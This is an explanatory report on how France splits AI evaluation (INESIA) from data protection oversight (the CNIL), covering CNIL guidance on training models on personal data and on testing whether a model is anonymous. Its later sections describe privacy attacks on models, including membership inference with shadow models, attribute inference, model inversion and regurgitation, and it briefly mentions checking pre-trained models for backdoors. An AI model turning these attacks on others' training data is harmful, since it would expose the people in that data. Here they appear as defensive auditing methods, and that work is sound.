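# INESIA and the CNIL: how France divides AI evaluation from data protection oversight

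## What are INESIA and the CNIL, and what does the CNIL's AI department do?

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is a federation of French public bodies that evaluates AI and studies its security. The government launched it in January 2025. The CNIL, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés, is France's independent data protection authority. It dates from 1978 and enforces the rules on the use of information about people, including in AI. It announced an AI department in 2023. The CNIL is not part of INESIA, but it works with several of INESIA's members.

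### INESIA

Clara Chappaz, then the minister in charge of AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Its founding members are four existing bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team of data scientists that gives technical help to digital regulators. Two government offices steer the group: the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which answers to the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE). According to LNE (2025), the state investment programme France 2030 also supports INESIA.

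*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from the think tank Institut Montaigne, appeared after Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and it warned that France was now behind. It had already recommended an evaluation centre that would pool the existing players, as a first step towards a full French AI authority. INESIA looks much like that first step. The national authority for digital affairs and AI that the prime minister announced on 30 April 2026 is a different body. A hearing record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes its task as imposing security rules on ministries.

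LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The institute also represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes. InDiplomacy, citing the foreign ministry, reports that France supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint testing exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported the institute's first published work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after INESIA's launch.

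INESIA's legal form matters more than its list of missions. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), which draws on the economy ministry's announcement, says the government brought the members together without creating a new legal structure. A federation with no legal personality cannot hire people, sign contracts or issue a binding decision in its own name, so its members have to do these things, each with its own staff and under its own statutes. The launch accounts from LNE, Campus France and the foreign ministry give no headcount or budget for INESIA and mention no power to demand access to a model or to make a developer fix one.

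These accounts do not mention the CNIL either, as a member or partner, and no official text appears to explain why. The membership seems not to have changed since the launch, though Campus France introduces the four bodies with "such as", which could mean there are others.

One possible reason the CNIL is not a member of INESIA is its independence from government. The CNIL inspects ministries as well as companies, and a seat in a group that the prime minister's secretariat and the economy ministry steer would fit awkwardly with that role. This is only a weak inference, because the CNIL readily works with INESIA's members individually. On 7 February 2025, a week after INESIA's launch, a paper on the cyber risks of AI systems was presented publicly. ANSSI lists the CNIL among the paper's institutional co-signatories, alongside Inria, LNE and PEReN, so all four INESIA members and the CNIL were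 involved in it. According to its *PANAME* page, the CNIL also leads a project with PEReN and ANSSI on testing models for privacy leaks. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) places the CNIL among the supervisory authorities the agency deals with, in the same group as the telecoms regulator and the competition authority. These sources document cooperation with INESIA's members, but not an agreement with INESIA itself.

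### The CNIL and the law it applies

Parliament created the CNIL through the data protection act of 6 January 1978. A college of 18 members runs it. Six come from the highest courts, four from parliament, two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council and one from the commission on access to administrative documents; the other five are qualified outsiders. The courts and assemblies choose their own representatives, while the prime minister and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint others. The president of the Republic names the chair, currently Marie-Laure Denis, who is in her second term. The CNIL is independent in that the college takes its own decisions, though its members may have political ties. When a parliamentary inquiry questioned Denis in April 2026, its chairman, the deputy Philippe Latombe, stepped aside for the session because he is a member of the CNIL.

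The CNIL had 298 staff and a budget of €28 million in 2024, according to its *Plan stratégique 2025-2028*. These resources have to cover every sector of the economy and the whole of the state, and AI is one of many subjects the CNIL handles.

Most of its work rests on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) records an example that Louis Dutheillet de La Mothe, the CNIL's secretary general, gave Paris councillors in September 2024. Someone trains an AI system on water-supply records that contain names, and a user who later asks it about a particular woman gets her water consumption, her address and the code of her meter. All of these are personal data, including the meter code, because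 it can be traced back to her.

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Processing covers practically anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and sorting it or using it to train a model. In the water example, the controller would probably be the local authority that runs the service and chose to build the system. A software company that only carried out the authority's instructions would be a "processor", with lighter duties.

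The controller also needs a legal basis, which is one of the six grounds on which the GDPR permits processing: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interest. A public water service would normally rely on its public task. A company that trains a chatbot on billions of web pages cannot realistically ask everyone who appears in them for consent, so it tends to rely on legitimate interest. That ground requires a lawful interest, processing that is necessary for that interest, and a check that people's rights do not outweigh it.

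Controllers generally do not need the CNIL's permission before processing personal data. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026), Denis told the inquiry under oath that the GDPR had abolished prior authorisation except in health research and had made organisations responsible for their own compliance. The regulation also applies to companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU. An AI developer in California or Paris can therefore usually start training a model without prior approval. The CNIL can advise developers before they start and use its enforcement powers afterwards.

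The CNIL can inspect an organisation, order it to bring its data processing into compliance, and fine it up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. From 2022 to 2024 it carried out 1,006 inspections, issued 495 formal notices to comply and imposed 150 sanctions totalling about €246 million. It ordered compliance far more often than it imposed sanctions, but these counts don't follow the same cases from start to finish, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Over the same three years the CNIL handled nearly 45,000 complaints. Denis said it now receives 20,000 a year, up from 7,000 before the GDPR.

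The CNIL's largest fines have little to do with AI. Denis counted €953 million in penalties since 2019 over cookies and other trackers, including €903 million against the biggest foreign platforms. Those cases were based on a separate European directive on electronic communications.

The CNIL spends at least as much time giving advice. Between 2022 and 2024 it gave 264 opinions on draft laws, decrees and similar texts and dealt with 4,414 requests for advice from professionals.

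### The AI department

The CNIL worked on AI well before it had an AI department. It ran a public debate on algorithms in 2017, published a white paper on voice assistants and took a position on "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse what people in the street are doing. It also gave the government an opinion on a system for targeting tax inspections. In August 2022 the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser and highest administrative court, published a study of AI in public administration. The Conseil recommended giving the CNIL more resources and making it a national supervisory authority for AI under the European regulation then in preparation, which became the AI Act.

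The CNIL (2023) announced its new AI department on 26 January 2023. The department began with five lawyers and specialised engineers and was given four tasks: to improve the understanding of AI systems inside the CNIL and among professionals and the public, to build expertise on privacy risks, to prepare for the AI Act, and to develop relations with researchers, start-ups and companies. Félicien Vallet was its head by the time of the Paris hearing in September 2024.

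The CNIL's AI department, set up with a staff of five, is in practice closer to an in-house technical bureau than to a separate regulator. It sits in the Technology and Innovation Directorate, whose director at the time, Bertrand Pailhès, had earlier coordinated the national AI strategy. The lawyers who write recommendations and answer the government's requests for advice work in another directorate, under Thomas Dautieu, and call on the AI department when a project is technically difficult. The department also supplies technical expertise when the CNIL investigates a complaint about an AI system or considers corrective measures. It contributes to the work of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and runs experiments with LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory.

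The CNIL started with training data. Organisations kept asking whether they could lawfully build databases for machine learning, and the CNIL promised recommendations on collecting and preparing data and on training. These would not cover the use of systems in production or the trained models themselves, including their distribution and reuse. Excluding trained models was significant because it postponed the question of whether a model can itself contain personal data, which the CNIL reserved for separate work.

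The Conseil d'État had a supervisory role in mind for the CNIL. The government's draft allocation of AI Act duties, drawn up by the DGCCRF (the consumer protection directorate) and the DGE (2025), gives the CNIL areas such as biometrics and employment and divides the rest among other bodies.

### The action plan of May 2023 and its results

The CNIL published an action plan for AI four months after announcing the department, while ChatGPT was in the news. *The CNIL's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (Observatoire de l'IA Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2023) sets out the plan's four parts: understanding AI systems and their effects on people, guiding their development, supporting innovative organisations, and auditing systems.

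Under the first heading, LINC produced a dossier on how generative AI works and the legal and security problems it raises. A more practical result is a tool that traces the family tree of openly published models. The CNIL updated it in August 2026. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it on new data or merge it with another, and publish the result, so a single original such as Llama or Kimi K3 may have many descendants. If the original has retained somebody's personal data, its descendants may have inherited it, and a person who wants the data removed needs to know which models may contain it.

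The guidance consists chiefly of how-to sheets explaining how the GDPR applies to the development of AI. They are "soft law", which means they create no new obligations but show developers how the CNIL interprets existing ones. Dutheillet de La Mothe told the Paris councillors that the EDPB, which works more slowly, or a court might later contradict the CNIL on some point. He said that developers who follow the sheets can still count on the CNIL to treat them as compliant, and that if the case law changes, the CNIL will announce the change and revise its advice. This assurance is very useful to a start-up whose bank wants to know whether its product is legal, but it does not bind courts or the authorities of other member states.

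The CNIL consults on drafts of the sheets before finalizing them. Of the 62 contributions it received on one batch, 28 came from private companies, 11 from professional bodies, four from law or consulting firms, and three from associations representing civil society, according to its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). The CNIL therefore heard far more from those it regulates than from those it protects. This kind of imbalance is common in technical consultations and does not prove that industry got its way.

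Later guidance covers the users of AI as well as its developers. In November 2026 the CNIL and the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the national health authority, published a guide to AI in care, presented on the CNIL's page *IA en contexte de soins*. The guide is for health professionals and organisations that deploy AI systems or use them with patients. It is meant to help them use AI safely and lawfully, respect patients' rights over their data, and meet a real need of patients or staff.

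Support, the third part, means working directly with a small number of projects. The best-known form is the "sandbox", a yearly programme on a single theme: health in 2021, education in 2022 and AI in public services in 2023. For the public-services round, the CNIL selected four AI projects and agreed to help four others that raised interesting data protection questions. One project, from the Nantes metropolitan authority, was about water consumption. A second programme, "reinforced support", has no set theme and lasts six months. The CNIL's staff and the project team list the legal and engineering problems, then meet every two weeks or every month to work through them one by one.

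Dutheillet de La Mothe said that organisations were very keen on these programmes but that the programmes took a lot of staff time, which is why each round accepts only a handful of participants. The CNIL tries to help other organisations by publishing what it learned, including the difficulties it met and the legal framework it applied. These publications may be the only help available to a city with a similar water project.

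He thought auditing was the hardest part. For 2023, the CNIL planned inspections of augmented cameras, fraud-detection algorithms and generative AI. But inspectors need a reliable test to check whether a model leaks personal data, and the project with PEReN and ANSSI aims to build one.

### The plan for 2025 to 2028

AI is the first of the four themes in the CNIL's current strategic plan, followed by the protection of minors, cybersecurity, and a combined theme of mobile apps and digital identity. The CNIL intends to continue much of its 2023 programme, including sharing expertise with researchers, companies and other regulators, supporting innovative projects, and clarifying the law, now with particular attention to how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

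The CNIL now pays more attention to the general public. It wants to teach people how AI systems work and help them get clear explanations when organisations use these systems to make decisions. It cites a 2024 survey by the pollster IFOP in which 79% of French adults were worried about the rise of generative AI. The themes also overlap. In November 2026 the CNIL's *IA et éducation* page presented a resolution on AI in education from the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities. The CNIL chairs the assembly's working group on digital education.

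The plan is more specific about inspections than its predecessor. The CNIL will keep checking AI used by the state and local authorities, especially augmented cameras, and will join other European authorities in inspections that include large language models. It also commits to designing a method and tools for checking AI systems at each stage from development to use. The CNIL still had this work to do two years after the department's creation, which suggests that its technical means of inspection lagged far behind its legal powers.

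## What does the CNIL ask of developers who train AI on personal data?

The CNIL's how-to sheets on AI cover designing a system, building a dataset and training a model, but not deployment. The sheets are soft law, but some of what they say restates the GDPR, such as the duty to tell people what a developer does with their data, and a developer who ignores those parts breaks the law. The rest is advice, and developers may protect people by other means if these work as well. When respondents to a consultation complained that the security measures were too demanding for small organisations, the CNIL replied that the measures were not mandatory in general and that each developer should choose the ones that suited its risks. A developer that departs from the sheets loses the CNIL's assurance that it will be treated as compliant, and has to show that its own measures are adequate.

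The CNIL published the first set of sheets on 8 April 2024, covering the purpose of a system, the reuse of databases, data minimisation, retention periods and impact assessments. In June 2024 it opened a consultation on seven more drafts. It published the sheets on informing people and on their rights on 7 February 2025. Those on legitimate interest and web scraping followed on 19 June, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis*. The last ones, on annotation, security and the status of trained models, appeared on 22 July with the CNIL's announcement *AI* (2025). The CNIL has not finished the draft on open-source models because it decided to cover that subject in a later sheet.

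### Purpose, responsibility and legal basis

A hypothetical French start-up, Palabre, wants to train a language model on posts from public discussion forums. The first step in the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of the sheets, is to state what the model is for, because the GDPR allows Palabre to use only the personal data that this purpose requires. A purpose such as "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad.

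The CNIL requires developers to define a purpose even for a general-purpose model, although some object that this is impossible because such models may acquire abilities that nobody planned. It relaxes the rule for these models, so Palabre can name the type of system, a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible, such as summarising texts and answering questions. As good practice, it can add the riskiest capabilities it foresees, the functions it has ruled out by design and how it will distribute the model. Scientific researchers may start with a less precise description and add detail as their work progresses.

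The relaxed rule does not restrict Palabre much, because almost any text is useful for a model that summarises and answers questions. A narrower purpose, such as answering questions about home repairs, would make posts about illness or politics irrelevant, so Palabre would have to leave them out.

Palabre chooses the forums and decides how to build the model, so it is the controller. It would also be the controller if a client had given it a goal and let it design the model. If the client had chosen the techniques as well, the client would be the controller and Palabre a processor. A contractor that scrapes the forums on Palabre's precise instructions is a processor, and must warn Palabre if it notices a compliance problem.

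Consent works best when people hand over their data directly and can refuse without losing anything. Palabre has no contact with the people who wrote the posts, so it will have to rely on legitimate interest.

### The legitimate interest test

The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) explains how to apply the test's three conditions. To be legitimate, an interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. It can be commercial, as the EU's Court of Justice accepted in the Tennisbond judgment of October 2024, which the CNIL cites. But an interest is not legitimate if the company could not legally deploy the product or if the product is unrelated to the company's activities.

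The processing must also be necessary. Palabre has to ask whether it could get the same result with anonymised posts or synthetic text, and whether it needs to store the posts in a form that identifies their writers.

The third condition, where Palabre's choices matter most, is a balance between the project's benefits and its effects on people. Benefits to users and the public count as well as the company's own. The CNIL gives the example of a firm that builds a tool against online property fraud, whose commercial interest matches its users' interest. Palabre has to weigh the benefits against people's loss of control over their old posts, the risk that the model memorises and repeats those posts, and the risk that it produces false statements about real people. The CNIL also worries that people will censor themselves online if they think companies collect everything they write.

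The balance depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. People who post on an open forum may know that strangers can copy their posts, but the CNIL does not assume they expect every possible reuse. When people expect confidentiality, the company needs consent. The CNIL gives the example of an online coaching service that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on conversations between clients and coaches.

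### Safeguards for scraping

Scraping means collecting content from websites automatically. The CNIL says in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) that scraping is not prohibited in itself and that each case needs its own analysis. France has no specific law on scraping, though the CNIL has asked for one.

The CNIL requires four measures. Palabre must decide in advance which categories of data it needs, filter out the others, delete any irrelevant data it collects by accident, and stay away from sites whose operators use a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file to oppose scraping. A robots.txt file lists the pages that an operator wants automated visitors to avoid.

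Depending on the risks, Palabre may need further safeguards. It can exclude health forums and similar sites by default, collect only posts that anyone can read without an account, pseudonymise them immediately, and publicise the project widely. It can also let people object before collection starts, without giving a reason. This last safeguard goes beyond the GDPR, which normally requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation.

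The CNIL is less clear about forums that forbid scraping only in their terms of service. Its summary includes such terms among the restrictions that put scraping outside people's reasonable expectations, but also lists respecting them as an additional safeguard. Excluding these forums is the cautious choice, especially since copyright or database law may also protect them.

The table applies the CNIL's criteria to five versions of Palabre's project.

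| What Palabre does | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapes every forum it can find, does nothing about memorisation and describes its purpose as "new services" | Fails | The CNIL's example of an image generator |
| Takes many precautions but ignores robots.txt files | Fails | A rule that the CNIL states outright |
| Uses only open forums, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights | Generally passes | The CNIL's example of a text model |
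| Does the same but adds posts that only registered members can read | Uncertain | Inference: open access is an additional safeguard |
| Buys a forum and trains on its members' private messages | Probably needs consent | The CNIL's coaching example |

A company that runs its own forum has an easier case than Palabre because it can reach the people whose data it uses, which Palabre mostly can't. The CNIL would generally let the company train a search assistant on its members' public posts if the company leaves out private messages, puts a notice on the homepage and lets members opt out in advance.

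The robots.txt rule is easy to check, but it protects forum users only indirectly, because the site's operator writes the file and the users have no say in it. The CNIL's *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a dossier from its innovation laboratory, describes such opt-out methods as fallible and unsuited to personal data.

The CNIL has already sanctioned companies over scraped data. Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* describes the cases of Clearview, which collected photographs for facial recognition, and Kaspr, which took contact details whose visibility LinkedIn users had restricted. Neither company was training a language model, but the Kaspr decision rested on the same idea of reasonable expectations.

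### Reused data, minimisation and retention

Palabre might prefer to download an existing archive of forum posts. The CNIL would then expect it to check and document four points:

- The archive's description names the source of the data.
- The archive does not obviously come from a crime, such as a data leak, and no court or authority has ordered its removal.
- There is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness, and the conditions of collection are well enough documented.
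- It contains no sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, or data about offences. If it does, Palabre should make further checks.

Whoever published the archive remains responsible for publishing it, and Palabre does not have to verify that the publisher met every GDPR obligation. But it must investigate if, for example, someone whose posts are in the archive reports a problem. The same checks apply when Palabre buys data from a broker.

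If a forum operator never told its members about AI training and wants to reuse their posts for it, it has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the members consent or a law authorises the reuse. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context in which the operator collected the posts, the type of data, the possible consequences for members and the safeguards.

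The GDPR's minimisation principle does not rule out very large datasets, but the CNIL asks developers to consider beforehand which personal data are useful, clean the dataset, and prefer the technique that gets a comparable result with the least personal data. Deep learning should therefore not be the default. Palabre could start with a small pilot on synthetic posts, then remove usernames, email addresses and duplicates from the real ones. Removing duplicates also reduces how much the model memorises.

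Palabre must also set a retention period. Once its developers no longer need the posts for their daily work, Palabre should normally delete them, but it may keep them for maintenance or improvement in separate storage with restricted access. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) allows longer periods where they are justified and the data are secure, particularly for expensive datasets that become standards in research.

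### Information and individual rights

People can object to the use of their posts only if they know about it. The GDPR normally requires individual notice but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. Palabre would have to collect more data about forum users just to contact them, so the CNIL would often accept a general notice on Palabre's website. If the posts come from a great many forums, the notice can list categories of sources with a few main examples. The CNIL also recommends leaving some time between the notice and the start of training, because people find it much harder to exercise their rights once the model is trained.

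This solution is practical for Palabre but gives forum users rather weak protection. Someone who asked for advice on a forum ten years ago is unlikely to read the privacy page of a start-up they have never heard of.

If one of them finds the notice and asks for a copy of her data, Palabre must search the training dataset. It doesn't have to collect more information just to identify her, but she may supply her old pseudonym or a link to her posts. The CNIL suggests keeping source addresses with scraped material where this adds no risk, since a thoroughly pseudonymised dataset is harder to search.

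If the GDPR also applies to the model, so does her right of access. If Palabre finds that the model has memorised her data, it must tell her and show her any outputs that contain them. If Palabre cannot determine whether the model has memorised her data, the CNIL recommends telling her that it may have.

She may also have the right to correct or erase her data or to object to their use. By default, Palabre should then retrain the model without the data, provided it still has the training set. It can deal with many requests in one round, and the CNIL allows up to three months. If Palabre shows that retraining would be disproportionate, it can put an effective filter around the model instead. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask such data to a list of blocked names. Palabre should also pass corrections and deletions on to anyone who has received the data.

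The advice on retention is in tension with the advice on retraining. Deleting the training set protects people against a leak, but the developer can then no longer use it to retrain the model without their posts.

### Annotation, security and impact assessment

Palabre may pay people to label posts, for instance as helpful or rude, so that the model learns to tell the difference. The labels are personal data if someone can link them to a person's post. They must be accurate, as objective as possible and limited to what the training requires. A label such as "depressed" would be health data even if the post never mentioned an illness. The GDPR prohibits sensitive labels like this one, with some exceptions.

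Several respondents to the consultation found the annotation advice burdensome, and some wanted the CNIL to limit it to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The CNIL refused, pointing out that a model trained on sensitive data about vulnerable people could pose a high risk under the GDPR even if nobody intended to sell it and the AI Act did not apply. It did relax its advice on objectivity, which it now treats as an aim where annotators have to use their judgement.

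On security, the CNIL recommends checking the reliability of data sources, tracking dataset versions, encrypting backups and controlling access. Developers should also check that any pre-trained model they use has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. The CNIL considers ordinary weaknesses in software, backups and interfaces more likely to expose training data today than sophisticated attacks on the model. Palabre should therefore address these ordinary weaknesses first.

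After the consultation, the CNIL welcomed several proposed additions, including an inventory of software components and a plan for restoring an earlier version after an incident. It declined to recommend homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, because it is still impractical in many cases. The CNIL also agreed to clarify that the sheet applies to fine-tuning, since many more companies fine-tune models than train them from scratch.

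The developer brings these decisions together in a data protection impact assessment, describing the processing, assessing the risks to people and planning how to reduce them. The CNIL strongly recommends an assessment when a project meets at least two of five criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, combined datasets, and new technology or innovative uses. Palabre's project does. An assessment is compulsory whenever a project poses significant risks, even if it meets fewer than two criteria. Palabre should carry out the assessment before collecting any posts, although the CNIL's summary lists it last.

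### What industry asked for

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with ties to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, supported the CNIL's general approach in its reply to the consultation, *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*. It agreed that legitimate interest suited AI development better than consent. It had doubts about two of the scraping safeguards, the limit to freely accessible posts and the right to object without giving a reason, and asked the CNIL to consider whether they were feasible and how they would affect model performance. It also argued that minimisation could not mean using less data than a high-quality model needs.

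The CNIL kept both safeguards in the final advice as measures that a developer may need, depending on the risks. This is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves Palabre to judge whether it needs them.

The advertising company Criteo (2024) wanted commercial work to have the same access to legitimate interest as scientific research. The final sheet accepts commercial interests, but this was hardly a concession to Criteo, since CIPL had already praised the draft for accepting them.

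### The EU's digital omnibus

The GDPR, on which these sheets are based, may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes to the AI Act are already in force, but those to the GDPR are not. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions can negotiate a final text. The Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The CNIL's advice on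 the existing GDPR still applies until the institutions agree.

The member states want to add an Article 88bis, which would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies would still have to carry out the balancing test, because it is part of that legal basis, and people would keep their right to object. If that is right, the article would mostly write into law what the CNIL already advises.

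Privacy advocates object to the article. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions on an earlier draft, argues more narrowly that the article would create a presumption in favour of AI companies. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance also opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

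The unions' argument is more convincing than noyb's, given Cornelißen's account of the text. A company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights, but it could cite Article 88bis as evidence that legislators favoured AI development. It could use the same argument to challenge the CNIL's rule on robots.txt, because that rule rests on the CNIL's own reading of what people reasonably expect.

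Two other changes would affect Palabre more directly. Forum posts often reveal illnesses or political opinions, and the member states would allow this sensitive data in a training set if the company had not collected it on purpose. Palabre would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The CNIL would probably have to revise its advice on sensitive data to fit this exception.

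Under the other change, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. If Palabre bought forum posts without usernames, it might claim that the GDPR, and therefore most of the CNIL's advice, did not apply to its dataset. That claim would often fail for posts that are still online, since anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original post and its username.

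## When does a trained model itself contain personal data, and how is that tested?

When Palabre finishes training, it has a large file of numbers, the model's parameters. The file doesn't contain the forum posts as text. Whether Palabre can delete the posts, publish the model and stop worrying about the GDPR depends on memorisation, which is a model's retention of particular training examples.

A model trained on photographs of faces should generalise, learning what faces have in common so that it works on people who were not in the photographs. But if the model is too complex, or trains for too long on a limited dataset, it also encodes individual examples, such as one person's face. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to test auditing software, explains that a model's outputs can reveal this memorisation. The model may answer with a probability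 close to 100% and almost no error on an example it has memorised, but with less certainty on unfamiliar data, and many attacks exploit this difference.

### The European rule

Europe's data protection authorities had no common position on whether a model could itself be personal data, and in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB for one. That December, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case whether it is.

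Some models can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Any other model is anonymous only if two things have an "insignificant" likelihood for every person in the training set: that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that queries bring it out, whether or not the user meant to obtain it. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

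Because the rule applies to "every person", a good average result is not enough. If Palabre's model reveals nothing about a million forum users but readily gives out the telephone number of one more, it is not anonymous.

Palabre also has to prove its claim. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that Palabre took effective measures, it can find that Palabre has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority may accept less testing for a model that only a few employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

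Developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, and the EDPB considers that even unlawful training should not affect the model's later use if that use involves no personal data. The GDPR still covers any personal data that users type into a chatbot. If the model is not anonymous, a company that deploys it should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the tests for anonymity were not demanding, a developer could avoid many of these requirements by calling its model anonymous.

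The opinion relies on European guidance on anonymisation from 2014, which the EDPB is now updating. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something meaningful about an individual. Data that fail any of these criteria need further analysis. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has more information.

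The third criterion is difficult to apply to AI models because they are built to make inferences. Suppose Palabre's model correctly infers that a forum user from Brest likes sailing. The EDPB suggests comparing results with and without the person's data. If a model trained without her posts makes the same inference, it comes from general patterns, such as the popularity of sailing in Brest. If only the model trained on her posts can make it, that model probably holds information about her. The test is clear in principle, but a company can hardly retrain a large language model for every person in its dataset.

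### Documentation and warning signs

The CNIL's how-to sheet *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the European rule. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must carry out the analysis, and a developer that concludes its model is anonymous must be able to show the CNIL its documentation. This documentation should contain any impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, the protective measures for each source of data, the remaining risks and, in most cases, the results of attack tests. It should cover attackers from the weakest to the strongest.

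The developer then looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data. The table lists the main ones. The remedy for overfitting comes from the EDPB's opinion, and the others come from the CNIL.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Names, faces, voices, addresses or exact birth dates in the training data | They identify people directly | Delete, generalise or pseudonymise them |
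| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorise these first | Remove them or group them with others |
| Duplicates | Repetition encourages memorisation | Remove exact and near duplicates |
| Many parameters for the volume of data | The model can encode individual details as well as general patterns | Use a smaller model |
| Overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data | The model has partly learned the examples themselves | Use regularisation, a group of techniques that limit overfitting |
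| No differential privacy | There is no formal limit on the influence of one record | Add random noise during training |

Other signs are the use of personal data for fine-tuning, a model designed to generate content that resembles its training data, and published attacks that worked on similar models. A single sign can be enough to require testing. The absence of signs doesn't prove that the model is anonymous, and neither does a quick trial in which a chatbot repeats no training text.

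Palabre has little choice but to test its model. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that trains a language model on huge, freely available text datasets without changing their content, and concludes that such an organisation must test. Palabre has removed usernames and duplicates, which helps, but people also mention names and addresses in the posts themselves.

Models that produce no text can also reveal personal data. In another of the CNIL's examples, a developer collects electricity consumption data from several households and trains a neural network to recognise which appliances they use. Only a few of these homes have a certain appliance, so the network may recognise it with much higher confidence in those homes than in homes outside the dataset. Someone who has a household's consumption data and can query the network could use this difference to work out whether the household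 was in the dataset. The CNIL identifies two warning signs in this example, rare data and a large number of parameters, and considers attack tests necessary.

Membership alone reveals something sensitive when the dataset is a register of psychiatric patients or the users of a dating app, though it may seem harmless when the dataset comes from a household energy study.

### Re-identification tests

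The household attack is an example of membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a model's training set included a given record. One version relies on how confident the model's answers are. In a more advanced version, the tester trains "shadow models" on their own data, including some records and leaving out others. The tester can then learn how a model's behaviour differs between the two groups and look for the same difference in the target model.

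Attribute inference starts from a partial profile, such as someone's age, sex and postcode, and uses the model's responses to find a missing detail such as income. Model inversion and reconstruction try to recreate an approximation of the training data, such as a recognisable though blurred face. For generative models, testers can also check for regurgitation, where prompts make the model reproduce training data.

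The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports to help doctors write up consultations. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the medical reports. The hospital can stop there if it treats the medical data as being as easy to extract as the public data and protects the model accordingly. Or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are, which takes more resources but may justify lighter safeguards.

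### What the numbers mean

Two rates describe how well a membership inference attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of records from the training set that the attack correctly identifies as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as members. Neither rate means much alone, since an attack that labels every record a member has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%, and so can't tell members from other records.

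Differential privacy puts a limit on the relation between the two. It is a property of the training procedure: replacing one record in the dataset must not change the probabilities of the possible results by much. Bellet (2025), in *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, a presentation by a researcher at Inria, gives the standard definition:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

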